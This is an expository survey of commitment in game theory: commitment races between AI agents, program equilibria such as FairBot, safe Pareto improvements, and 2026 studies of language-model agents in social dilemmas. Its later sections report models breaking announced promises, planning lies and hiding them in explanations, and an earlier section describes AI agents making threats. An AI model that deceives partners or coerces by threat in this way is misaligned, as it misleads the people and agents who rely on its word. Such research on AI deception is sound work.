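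| | Commit to straight | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit to straight** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Wait** | 2, 7 | 14/3, 14/3 |

When both drivers can commit, choosing whether to do so is another game of Chicken, because each driver's best response is to commit if the other waits and to wait if the other commits. The drivers now face the problem of who will wait instead of who will swerve.

If nothing distinguishes the drivers, the commitment stage makes both worse off. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each commits with probability 7/13 and expects about 3.23, compared with 4.67 without the commitment stage. They crash nearly one time in three instead of one time in nine. If they get a second chance to commit after both have waited, their expected payoff falls further, to 2.43. With more chances, it approaches 2, which is what a driver gets by giving way. A coin toss to decide who may throw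 out the wheel would give each an expected payoff of 4.5, but they would then be coordinating through the coin toss rather than through commitment alone.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1993) study this kind of game in general in an earlier paper, *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*. Each player can fix an action in the first period or wait until the second, and a player who waits sees what the other has fixed. They prove that, in almost all games, a mixed equilibrium survives only if neither player could do better by being the only one to commit. In Chicken, each driver could get 7 instead of 14/3 by doing so, so the mixed equilibrium doesn't survive. But every pure equilibrium survives, so the drivers still have two and no way to choose between them.

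The number of chances to commit can also decide which player gets their preferred outcome. In one example, simultaneous play gives Rowena 1 and Colin 2, while a commitment by Rowena changes the payoffs to 2 for her and 1 for him. If there is one chance to commit, she takes it. If there are two, she can wait for the second, so Colin uses the first to fix his own action and restore the original result. With three, Rowena has to commit at the first. To predict the outcome, an analyst would have to know whether the number of chances is odd or even, which nobody is likely to know in practice.

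The stag hunt turns out much better. In Aumann's version, a hunter never gains by committing early to hares, because waiting and then hunting hares is at least as good whatever the other does, and sometimes better. If both hunters understand this, one who commits early to the stag is certain to get 9, because the other has either done the same or waited and will join him. Van Damme and Hurkens use this reasoning for a game whose payoffs are ranked the same way. A visible commitment can therefore succeed in the game where Aumann thought a promise was worthless. But commitment doesn't solve every coordination problem. If the players get 2 each for matching on one action, 1 each for matching on the other and 0 for a mismatch, both may still commit to the worse action because they fear that waiting will end in a mismatch.

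Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, remove the bad outcome from such games as well. In their model, committing slightly lowers a player's payoff, and players can publicly give up the right to commit. If both intended to hunt hares, either hunter would gain by committing to the stag, since 9 minus a little is more than 7. They can't both commit in equilibrium, because a hunter who expects the other to commit does better by not committing. In the only equilibrium outcome, both hunt the stag, and they can reach it without committing to anything. (This result covers only equilibria in which nobody randomises over commitments.) The proof requires one equilibrium to be better for both players than the others, so it doesn't apply to Chicken.

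### Giving up some options and keeping others

A player can commit by ruling out some strategies without settling on a single action. In Renou's *Commitment games* (2009), each player first gives up some strategies, and then both play the game with those that remain. He shows that players can reach an efficient outcome in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, where reasoning backward from the last round would otherwise lead them to defect from the start.

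We can see how this could work with three rounds. Before play, each player gives up every plan except two. One is to defect in all three rounds, and the other is to follow the grim trigger, even in the last round. The payoffs over the three rounds are:

| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 9, 9 | 2, 7 |
| **Always defect** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

Neither player can now defect only in the last round, so cooperating throughout is an equilibrium. Each player sees what the other has given up before choosing between their own two plans. If one player refuses to give up any plans, hoping to cooperate twice and then defect for a total of 11, the other can respond by always defecting, which leaves the player who refused with 3. Each keeps the plan to always defect because a player committed only to cooperating could not punish a partner who gave up nothing.

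However, as with endless repetition, the choice between these two plans is a stag hunt. Here the grim trigger is better only if the other player chooses it with probability above 1/3. Dutta and Ishii note that, in Renou's model and similar ones, the power to commit adds equilibrium outcomes without removing the original pure equilibria.

Some of the new outcomes are better than anything the players could reach before. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), in *Bilateral commitment*, show that in some games, commitments can lead to an outcome that both players prefer to every original Nash equilibrium. Dutta and Ishii have a simple example of such a game:

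| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 7 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Colin, who chooses the column, does better with B whatever Rowena chooses. Rowena therefore chooses B too, and each gets 1. If Colin visibly gives up B, Rowena prefers A, and each gets 3. The same step would fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where Rowena would take advantage of it.

### Commitment races

If committing first is valuable, players may rush to do it. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument about advanced AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because giving in is better than suffering the threatened harm. It also makes threats when it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others.

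"Before" here refers to what an agent has learned about the others when it commits, not to clock time. If Rowena studies Colin first and finds that he has already committed to going straight, she will swerve. If she commits to going straight without finding out, she may win, or they may both crash. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each can lose by being the one who learns first and adapts.

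Kokotajlo's main example is two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who makes unreasonable demands, but have slightly different ideas of what is reasonable. Suppose Rowena and Colin are dividing 100 units, and Rowena has no use for more than 50. One standard, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives her 50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, so she receives about 33 and he receives about 67. If she has committed to refusing less than 50 and he to refusing less than 67, they get nothing, even though each demand follows a recognised standard of fairness.

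One objection is that clever agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to do so. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats. He thinks the difficulty of binding themselves and concern for their reputation hold people back, and may hold AI systems back less. He doesn't estimate how likely such races are, and says he isn't certain they are a big problem. The argument is strongest for agents that always adapt to whatever they find, as the second driver in Chicken does.

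A careful reasoner may not be such an agent. Suppose Colin knows that Rowena's policy is to go straight with probability r if he throws out his wheel. Committing is then worth 7(1 − r) to him. If both would otherwise wait and expect 14/3, he does better by waiting when r is above 1/3. Colin gains by committing first only if Rowena usually yields to people who commit, and the payoff table doesn't require her to have that policy.

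But once the wheel is gone, Rowena loses 2 by going straight, so her policy is also a threat that subgame perfection rules out. She needs a way to bind herself to it, and Colin has to know about it before he commits. Kokotajlo allows for this by saying that a victim can escape by being the first to commit credibly to not giving in, so Rowena is in the race to commit too. Her policy also can't deter someone who has already committed without learning about her, and two players with the same policy may disagree about which of them committed first. The policy works best when Colin can check how she will respond before he does anything irreversible, for example by reading the program that will steer her car.

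## Can players that read each other's programs cooperate without an enforcer?

If Colin can read the program that will steer Rowena's car, his choice can depend on how she would respond to it, although neither has moved yet. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz turned this idea into a formal game, which the players play once:

1. Rowena and Colin each write a program and submit it without having seen the other's.
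2. Each program receives the text of the other program as its input.
3. Both programs run, and each outputs a move in the original game, such as "cooperate" or "defect".
4. The players get the payoffs for those two moves.

Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves. (Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing the concept in 1988.)

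Suppose Colin submits the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect" in the prisoner's dilemma. Rowena gets 3 by submitting the same program. If she submits anything else, Colin's program defects and she gets at most 1. The same is true for Colin if Rowena submits this program, so the two copies are an equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

In the ordinary game, Rowena gains 2 by switching from cooperation to defection because Colin's move stays the same. Here she can change her move only by changing her program, and Colin's program responds by defecting. Because his program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, he never cooperates alone and gets 0. In the stag hunt, a hunter has no such protection against trusting the wrong partner.

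However, the equilibrium is fragile. If Rowena adds a single space to her version, the texts differ and both programs defect. They also defect if she writes hers in Python and he writes his in C++. Players who haven't agreed on the exact text have to guess it. If ten versions are equally prominent and each player picks one at random, they match one time in ten, and each player's expected payoff is 1.2 instead of 3. A program could contain a list of acceptable versions, but someone would have to work out that list in advance.

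### Cooperation by proof

A program could instead run the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program they call FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it may seem likely that each would wait for the other and then defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and that all of them either gave the wrong answer or had an invalid argument for the right one.

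Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. The proof system can prove this from their code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. The FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

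The proof of Löb's theorem helps explain why this isn't assuming the conclusion, though it may look that way. The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then P is true."

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S, it can prove P.
2. We already have "if P is provable, then P is true". So if S is provable, P is true.
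3. The last sentence of step 2 is S itself, so we have now proved S.
4. Since S is provable, step 2 gives us P.

The regress stops because neither FairBot has to run the other. One finite proof covers both.

Barasz and colleagues mostly let their programs search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch shows that two FairBots that search only proofs of up to k characters also cooperate, provided k is large enough. If k is too small, they find no proof and defect. His result also covers two different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

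FairBot can't be exploited if its proof system proves only true statements, because such a system can't prove that a defector cooperates. A player who faces FairBot gets at most 1 by defecting and at most 3 by cooperating, so two FairBots are a program equilibrium.

Searching for a proof takes the most computation. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters, too many for a program to try them all. Real theorem provers search more efficiently, but they need code that they can analyze. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

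FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. No program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

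### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, makes simulation work by having a program cooperate with a small probability ε without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

When two copies of the program play each other, each simulation usually starts another, but at every level the program has a probability ε of cooperating without running a further simulation. All the levels above copy this move, so both players are certain to cooperate. If ε is 0.05, a program runs 19 simulations on average, and the chance that it runs 100 or more is about 0.6 per cent.

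A player who submits a program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. With ε = 0.05 this averages 1.2, far less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The player could also defect only some of the time, but by our calculation this is no better than always cooperating if ε is at most 1/3. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The probability 1 − ε corresponds to the discount factor δ, and tit for tat sustains cooperation in our prisoner's dilemma when δ is at least 2/3.

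This program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with a defector with probability ε. It also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as FairBot does. But it only has to run the other program, so it can play against a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse.

Oesterheld (2022) examines whether different designs are compatible in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. We can apply Löb's theorem to a simple case in which FairBot meets the simulating program. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it is certain to cooperate if FairBot does. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would in turn make the simulating program cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and if FairBot can search far enough to find it, both programs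 cooperate.

Simulation becomes harder with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, each of which usually starts two more, so the simulations may multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. The programs then finish with probability 1, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite because the number of simulations grows exponentially with depth.

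### Which outcomes can conditional commitments support?

The method of comparing texts also works in other games. The players choose a target outcome, and each submits a program that plays its part if the other program is the expected one and punishes any other program as harshly as possible. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any payoffs that players could produce by choosing moves independently, at random if necessary, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues proved a similar result for their simulating programs, but showed that programs based on simulation can't support all these payoffs unless they share a source of randomness.

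In 2010 Adam Kalai and three colleagues published a folk theorem for commitments in general. In their model, each player chooses a commitment device, which picks a move that can depend on the others' devices. The theorem resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but it applies to games played only once and doesn't require patient players. In Chicken, for example, two drivers can submit programs that swerve for each other and go straight against anything else. Both drivers then swerve and get 6. A driver who submitted a different program would get at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. The private recommendations described earlier could raise their average only to 5.25.

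### What if the players have secrets?

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the theorem to players with private information. In its main example, one country offers another a division of territory. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it makes a low offer. If the second country is actually strong, it rejects the offer and goes to war.

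The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which is in one of two places. Suppose the first country gains 2 from a surprise attack that hits the weak point and loses 3 from one that misses. It won't attack while it has to guess, because it would lose 0.5 on average, but it will attack once inspectors have found the weak point. A strong country may therefore prefer war to letting the inspectors in.

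A conditional commitment solves this problem. The second country's device admits the inspectors only if the first country's device is bound to make an acceptable offer and not to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome in which each player expects, based on what they know, at least as much as they could expect if the others punished them. If players can't verifiably disclose their information, the outcome must also give nobody a reason to misrepresent what they know. Françoise Forges proved this version of the result in 2013.

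In Baliga and Morris's investment example, a low-cost firm couldn't distinguish itself by claiming to have low costs, because a high-cost firm would make the same claim. The low-cost firm could solve this by opening its accounts, which wouldn't hurt it. Conditional disclosure matters when the other side could exploit the information.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also turn their devices into programs that simulate each other. These programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally, so a player may gain a little by deviating, but never more than

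u × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1],

where u is the highest payoff in the game. With ε = 0.01 this is about 2 per cent of u, and with ε = 0.1 it is about 23 per cent.

### Who guarantees that the program runs?

All these results assume that the program Colin reads is the one that makes Rowena's move. If she can show him FairBot and secretly run a program that defects, she gets 5. Suppose Colin has a check that detects a switch with probability c, and his program defects when it detects one. Rowena then expects 5 − 4c from switching, so she stays honest only if c is at least 1/2.

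The players still need an enforcer to ensure that their programs run unaltered. Unlike a court, it doesn't have to decide whether Rowena kept her promise, so it needs no information about what she and Colin agreed, or even what game they are playing. That may make it easier to build.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, most of whom worked at blockchain organisations, discuss several ways to provide this guarantee:

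- A trusted mediator can run the programs. But it may take bribes or exploit what it learns. On blockchains, the operators who put transactions in order can see a trade coming and insert their own just before it.
- A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program produced a particular output. In 2023 this was possible for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but it made them 10 to 20 times slower.
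- Monitoring with penalties is cheaper, but it fails if a single breach pays more than the penalty costs. Sun and colleagues cite a case with losses of $20 million.

DiGiovanni and Clifton add that code may reveal a player's secrets to anyone who reads it. They suggest putting copies of the players' AI agents in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other in full but report only their moves and agreed disclosures. The players would then have to trust the box.

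### What if the programs make incompatible demands?

Rowena and Colin still choose their programs simultaneously, and many pairs of programs are equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. In Chicken, one equilibrium gives both drivers 6, and another gives Rowena 7 and Colin 2. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that FairBot's counterparts in other games leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem, but offer no way to resolve it.

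The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes two systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. If each learns of the other's commitment only after making its own, they are locked into conflict. This is a commitment race of the kind Kokotajlo describes. Either system could promise to back down if the demands were incompatible, but the other might exploit that promise by demanding more.

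One proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2021. It changes how the players bargain and leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with.

Suppose Rowena's program demands 50 of 100 units and Colin's demands 80. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning everything but loses 40 in the fighting, so each expects 10. Even if they can't agree on a fair division, they could keep their demands and agree to add a clause to both programs that settles any clash by a simulated fight with the same odds. Each would then expect 50.

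But a less damaging fight makes it more tempting to demand a lot. Suppose Colin could get 50 for certain by asking for it. Without the clause, demanding 80 is better only if Rowena gives in with a probability above 4/7. With the clause, he gets 80 if she gives in and expects 50 if she doesn't, so he expects to do at least as well by demanding 80. Rowena should therefore accept the clause only if Colin demands the same amount as he would have if she had refused. The Center calls this condition participation independence.

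The Center's agenda also summarises a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which gives conditions under which each player would choose to take part in such a scheme. In their version, nobody ends up worse off than by giving in completely, so Rowena would get at least 20 and Colin at least 50. The conditions are demanding:

- The players commit independently of each other.
- They don't expect players who reject the scheme to bargain harder against those who accept it.
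- They can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs.

Without such conditions, players might also insist on different improvements and be back where they started.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement redirects threats. Suppose Rowena's agent cares a little about some worthless tokens, and gives in to threats against them exactly as often as to equally credible threats against her property. If destroying the tokens costs Colin slightly less than destroying the property, he will threaten the tokens, and nobody loses anything valuable if he carries out the threat. But if the agent gives in less often to threats against the tokens, Colin will go back to threatening her property.

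These schemes work only if the players haven't already made commitments that rule them out. The Center plans to test whether language models recommend such commitments. Its researchers have found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

### Can language models write and read such programs?

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested both abilities. In the reading test, language models saw the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models were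 less accurate on strategies that involve chance.

Newer models may well do better, but the task is easier than the one FairBot faces, because FairBot has to predict how a program will respond to it when that program may also be predicting what FairBot will do.

In the writing test, two copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, wrote programs that played against each other. Each program received the other's code and played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. The models then saw each other's code and results and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The researchers told some models only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, and some to use deception where it helped.

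The deceptive and the purely self-interested models took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs soon became simpler, and many turned into variants of tit for tat. They used the opponent's code most in the first set of ten rounds, and later relied mainly on the opponent's past moves.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the coin game, the purely self-interested type took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative type and the deceptive type could each form a stable population. They describe these results as approximate program equilibria. In a program equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to any other program, but the simulation compares only three sets of instructions.

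The experiment is also weak evidence about cooperation in a single round. Over ten rounds, tit for tat can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code, and Kimi K2's training data probably included many descriptions of that strategy. A more direct test would have each model submit one program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a program can reward cooperation only by examining or running the other program.

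## How do AI agents behave when they can promise but cannot bind themselves?

In 2026, several research teams had language models play games in which the models could announce one action and then take another. Nobody enforced the announcements, so the models, like two hunters who phone each other the night before a hunt, could make promises but could not bind themselves to keep them.

AI companies have since replaced the larger models in these experiments. For example, OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5. The exact percentages below may therefore be out of date, but the differences between games and between experimental designs may hold for longer.

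### Promises that the experimenters assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They used six games with three to five players:

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma** | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment (5 or 10) minus an equal share of the bill (2 or 8 per dish) |
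| **Public goods** | Put 0 to 5 tokens into a pool | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pool |
| **Weakest link** | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 × lowest effort in the group − 2 × own effort |
| **Tragedy of the commons** | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Own catch, or 0 for everyone if the group catches more than 3 fish per person |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteers; the rest get 1 if someone volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
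| **El Farol bar** | Go to the bar or stay at home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, otherwise −5; 0 at home |

The first two games are prisoner's dilemmas for a group. In one, with five diners, the expensive dish brings 5 more in enjoyment but adds only 1.2 to the diner's share of the bill, so ordering it is the dominant strategy. In the other, a player who puts a token into the pool gets back only 0.3 of it. The other four games have several equilibria, so the players have to coordinate.

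Each test involved one model and no live opponents. The prompt described the game and told the model that its goal was to maximise its payout. It then stated what the model had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and asked for the model's actual action. The researchers asked about each possible combination of announcements five times and used the most common answer.

On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made almost no difference.

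These figures should be compared with those of a model that ignored its own announcement completely. Because the researchers paired each announcement the model could have made with each situation the others could have created, such a model would match its announcement half the time in the games with two actions and one time in six in the games with six. Averaged over the three games of each kind, it would break its promise in 66.7 per cent of scenarios. GPT-5-mini matched the predicted rate in every game, so its average was also 66.7 per cent. Seven of the other eight models had lower averages, so the announcements seem to have had some influence on them.

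In many of the scenarios, game theory also predicts that the player will deviate, because the announced actions aren't an equilibrium. Suppose two fishermen have announced 4 fish each and the model has announced 2. If they all keep their word, they catch 10 fish, the lake collapses and everyone gets 0. If the model catches 1 fish instead, it gets 1 and the others get 4 each. This counts as a broken promise, although all three gain from it. Similarly, in the weakest-link game, a model that has announced an effort of 5 when someone else has announced 2 can save 6 by cutting its effort to 2, and nobody else loses.

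Shi and colleagues separate profitable deviations that hurt the group from those that don't. When a harmless one was available, the models took it 72.9 per cent of the time. They took harmful ones 38.4 per cent of the time. Only some of the models showed this restraint. In public goods games, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B deviated whenever it was profitable, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in a little over half of those cases, and Qwen3-30B never did.

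Some deviations are hard to explain by payoffs. In the three-player El Farol game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in all six scenarios. In three of them, deviating would have lost it money if the other players had kept their word.

The models were prompted to care only about maximising the payout, whereas people may also care about keeping their word. A model that follows this instruction literally should give no weight to its promise, so the results partly measure how well the models obey the prompt.

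### Did the models mention their promises?

Shi and colleagues asked each model to explain its choice briefly and had another model, GPT-5.1, grade how clearly the explanation acknowledged the broken promise. They conclude that models mostly break promises without showing any awareness of doing so.

Their counts only just support "mostly". Of 20,428 explanations for broken promises, 49.6 per cent left out the announcement and another 4.3 per cent mentioned it without acknowledging any change. The two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, produced 45 per cent of the explanations that left it out. The other seven models left it out of about 38 per cent of their explanations. Leaving it out is also weak evidence about how a model made its choice, since the prompt asked for only a brief explanation and the announcement doesn't affect the payout.

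In some of the printed explanations, the model makes a different mistake and treats an announcement as a completed action. In the fishing game, one model wrote that the others "have already caught 8 fish", when they had only said they would. A model that reasons like this relies on the others' promises while breaking its own. That may work against opponents who keep their word, but it will fail in a group where everyone does the same.

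### Promises that the agents chose themselves

A model given an assigned announcement did not choose to make that promise. Shi and colleagues think that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own too. But those models might instead keep promises they chose to make. Vanberg's students kept their own promises more often than promises someone else had made to the same partner.

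In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions of each game. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made their announcements in turn, so later speakers heard the earlier announcements, and chose their actions privately. After seeing the results, they rated how much they trusted each other, and these ratings went into the next round's prompt.

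The table shows how often agents broke their promises in groups that all used the same model, followed by their average payoff per round:

| Game | Best possible average | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma** | 3 | 96.7%, 2.00 | 26.7%, 2.00 | 98.4%, 2.99 |
| **Public goods** | 7.5 | 25.5%, 5.15 | 19.8%, 5.59 | 87.6%, 5.38 |
| **Weakest link** | 5 | 15.3%, 0.62 | 0.0%, 5.00 | 25.0%, 2.44 |
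| **Tragedy of the commons** | 3 | 74.2%, 1.12 | 53.8%, 1.15 | 10.1%, 2.05 |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 0.8 | 29.2%, −0.73 | 61.9%, −1.39 | 65.7%, −0.38 |
| **El Farol bar** | 4 | 49.3%, −0.88 | 36.6%, 0.71 | 98.6%, 0.01 |

None of the three models was consistently honest or dishonest. Meta's Llama kept about 90 per cent of its promises in the fishing game and almost none in the El Farol game. The Claude agents never broke a promise in the weakest-link game, and all of them chose the highest effort in every round.

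Agents can also be honest without cooperating. In the weakest-link game, the GPT agents broke 57 per cent of their promises in the first round and 11 per cent in the last, but their payoffs stayed below 1. This suggests they learned to promise little and mostly keep those promises.

### Why did one group of promise-breakers earn more?

In the diner's dilemma, the GPT and Llama agents broke their promises almost equally often, but the GPT agents earned 2.00 per round and the Llama agents earned 2.99. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, so each paid 8 for a meal worth 10. The Llama agents did the reverse, so each paid 2 for a meal worth 5.

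The GPT agents behaved like most of the speakers in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, who promised to cooperate and then defected. The Llama agents' behaviour is harder to explain. While the others were ordering cheap dishes, a Llama agent could have earned 3.8 more in that round by keeping its word and ordering the expensive one. The agents went on cooperating even though they gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 meant that the other agent would definitely defect or lie.

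Like the GPT agents, the Claude agents all announced the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. In the second round, only 6 per cent of them broke their promises, and the rate stayed below 30 per cent after that. Their average payoff was still 2.00 because they kept ordering the expensive dish, though they now usually said so. Their trust ratings rose from 1.00 to 2.92.

In the public goods game, the GPT and Claude agents both became more honest. By the last round, the GPT agents were breaking only 5 per cent of their promises but contributing almost nothing. The Claude agents were breaking 8 per cent and averaging 6.07, which means they contributed about two tokens each.

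In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, every Llama and Claude agent got −5, so nobody in any of their groups had volunteered. Every broken promise was therefore a promise to volunteer, and 98 per cent of the Llama agents and 60 per cent of the Claude agents broke one. Each may have counted on another agent to keep its promise.

In El Farol, the Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home. Two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each, without costing the others anything. An agent that stays at home gets 0 whatever the others do, so it had nothing to gain in that round by claiming that it would go. (It might have hoped to influence later rounds, but it almost never went in those either.)

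### Did the agents plan to break their promises?

Each agent's private plan included both its intended action and its announcement. In the diner's dilemma, GPT and Llama agents had already planned to break nearly all the promises they broke. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT agents had planned to break only 4.5 per cent of the promises they broke. In that game, the agents mostly announced what they had planned, received the other announcements and then chose a different action.

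The planning stage may itself encourage agents to break promises. Its prompt first asked what action the agent planned to take and then, separately, what it would say in public. The agent saw its plan again when it made its announcement and when it acted. In this respect, the agent resembles Charness's speakers who filled in their decision sheets before writing a message, and who broke far more promises than those who wrote the message first.

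Running the same games without a written plan would show how much of the promise-breaking comes from writing one. Shi and colleagues also point out that a written plan may not show how the model arrives at its choice.

### What happened when different models played together?

Shi and colleagues also put one agent into a group with four agents that used a different model. These were the average payoffs in the diner's dilemma when the lone agent announced first:

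| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A lone Llama agent did worse when it announced last, even though it had already heard what the other agents said. In that position, it earned 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

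Shi and colleagues think the models interpret announcements differently. In their view, the Llama agent treats announcements as commitments and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude agents treat them as cheap talk and order the expensive dish.

We can infer the agents' orders from their payoffs. Everyone at the table pays the same share of the bill, so two diners' payoffs differ only by the 5 extra that the expensive dish brings. By our calculation, when one Llama agent joined a table of GPT agents or a table of Claude agents, the others ordered the expensive dish practically every time. The Llama agent, which announced first, ordered the cheap dish about 31 per cent of the time with GPT agents and about 52 per cent of the time with Claude agents. Each cheap order lowered its payoff by 3.8.

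This confirms how the Llama agent lost money, but it doesn't show that the agent believed the others. In all-Llama groups, the agents ordered the cheap dish after hearing the others announce the expensive one, so they evidently didn't need a promise to cooperate. Shi and colleagues also found that Claude agents' orders matched the lone Llama agent's announcement 80 per cent of the time, while the Llama agent's orders matched their announcements only 55 per cent of the time. We would expect the opposite if the Llama agent had been the one following announcements.

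One combination also reversed the result. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53. By our calculation, the GPT agents in these groups ordered the cheap dish about nine times in ten. We therefore can't tell who will lose just from which models are playing.

One agent can earn more than another without exploiting it. In El Farol, a lone Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged a payoff of 7.40, while the Llama agents averaged about 0.04. The Claude agent went to the bar while the Llama agents avoided it, and the Llama agents earned no less than they did in an all-Llama group.

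A researcher could test whether Llama follows announcements by keeping the game and the history fixed and changing only what the other agents announce. If the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish more often when the others announced "cheap", this would support Shi and colleagues' explanation.

### Do messages help when the agents are less capable?

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3. Pairs of agents using the same model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, a stag hunt or Harmony, in which the cooperative action is dominant. The researchers presented each game in six ways, for example as a business decision or a matter of international relations. In half the games, both agents wrote a one-sentence message before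 each round, and neither saw the other's message until both had written one.

Agents changed actions from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages, but only 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Messages also increased the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and raised payoffs by about 0.4 to 1.0 per agent per round.

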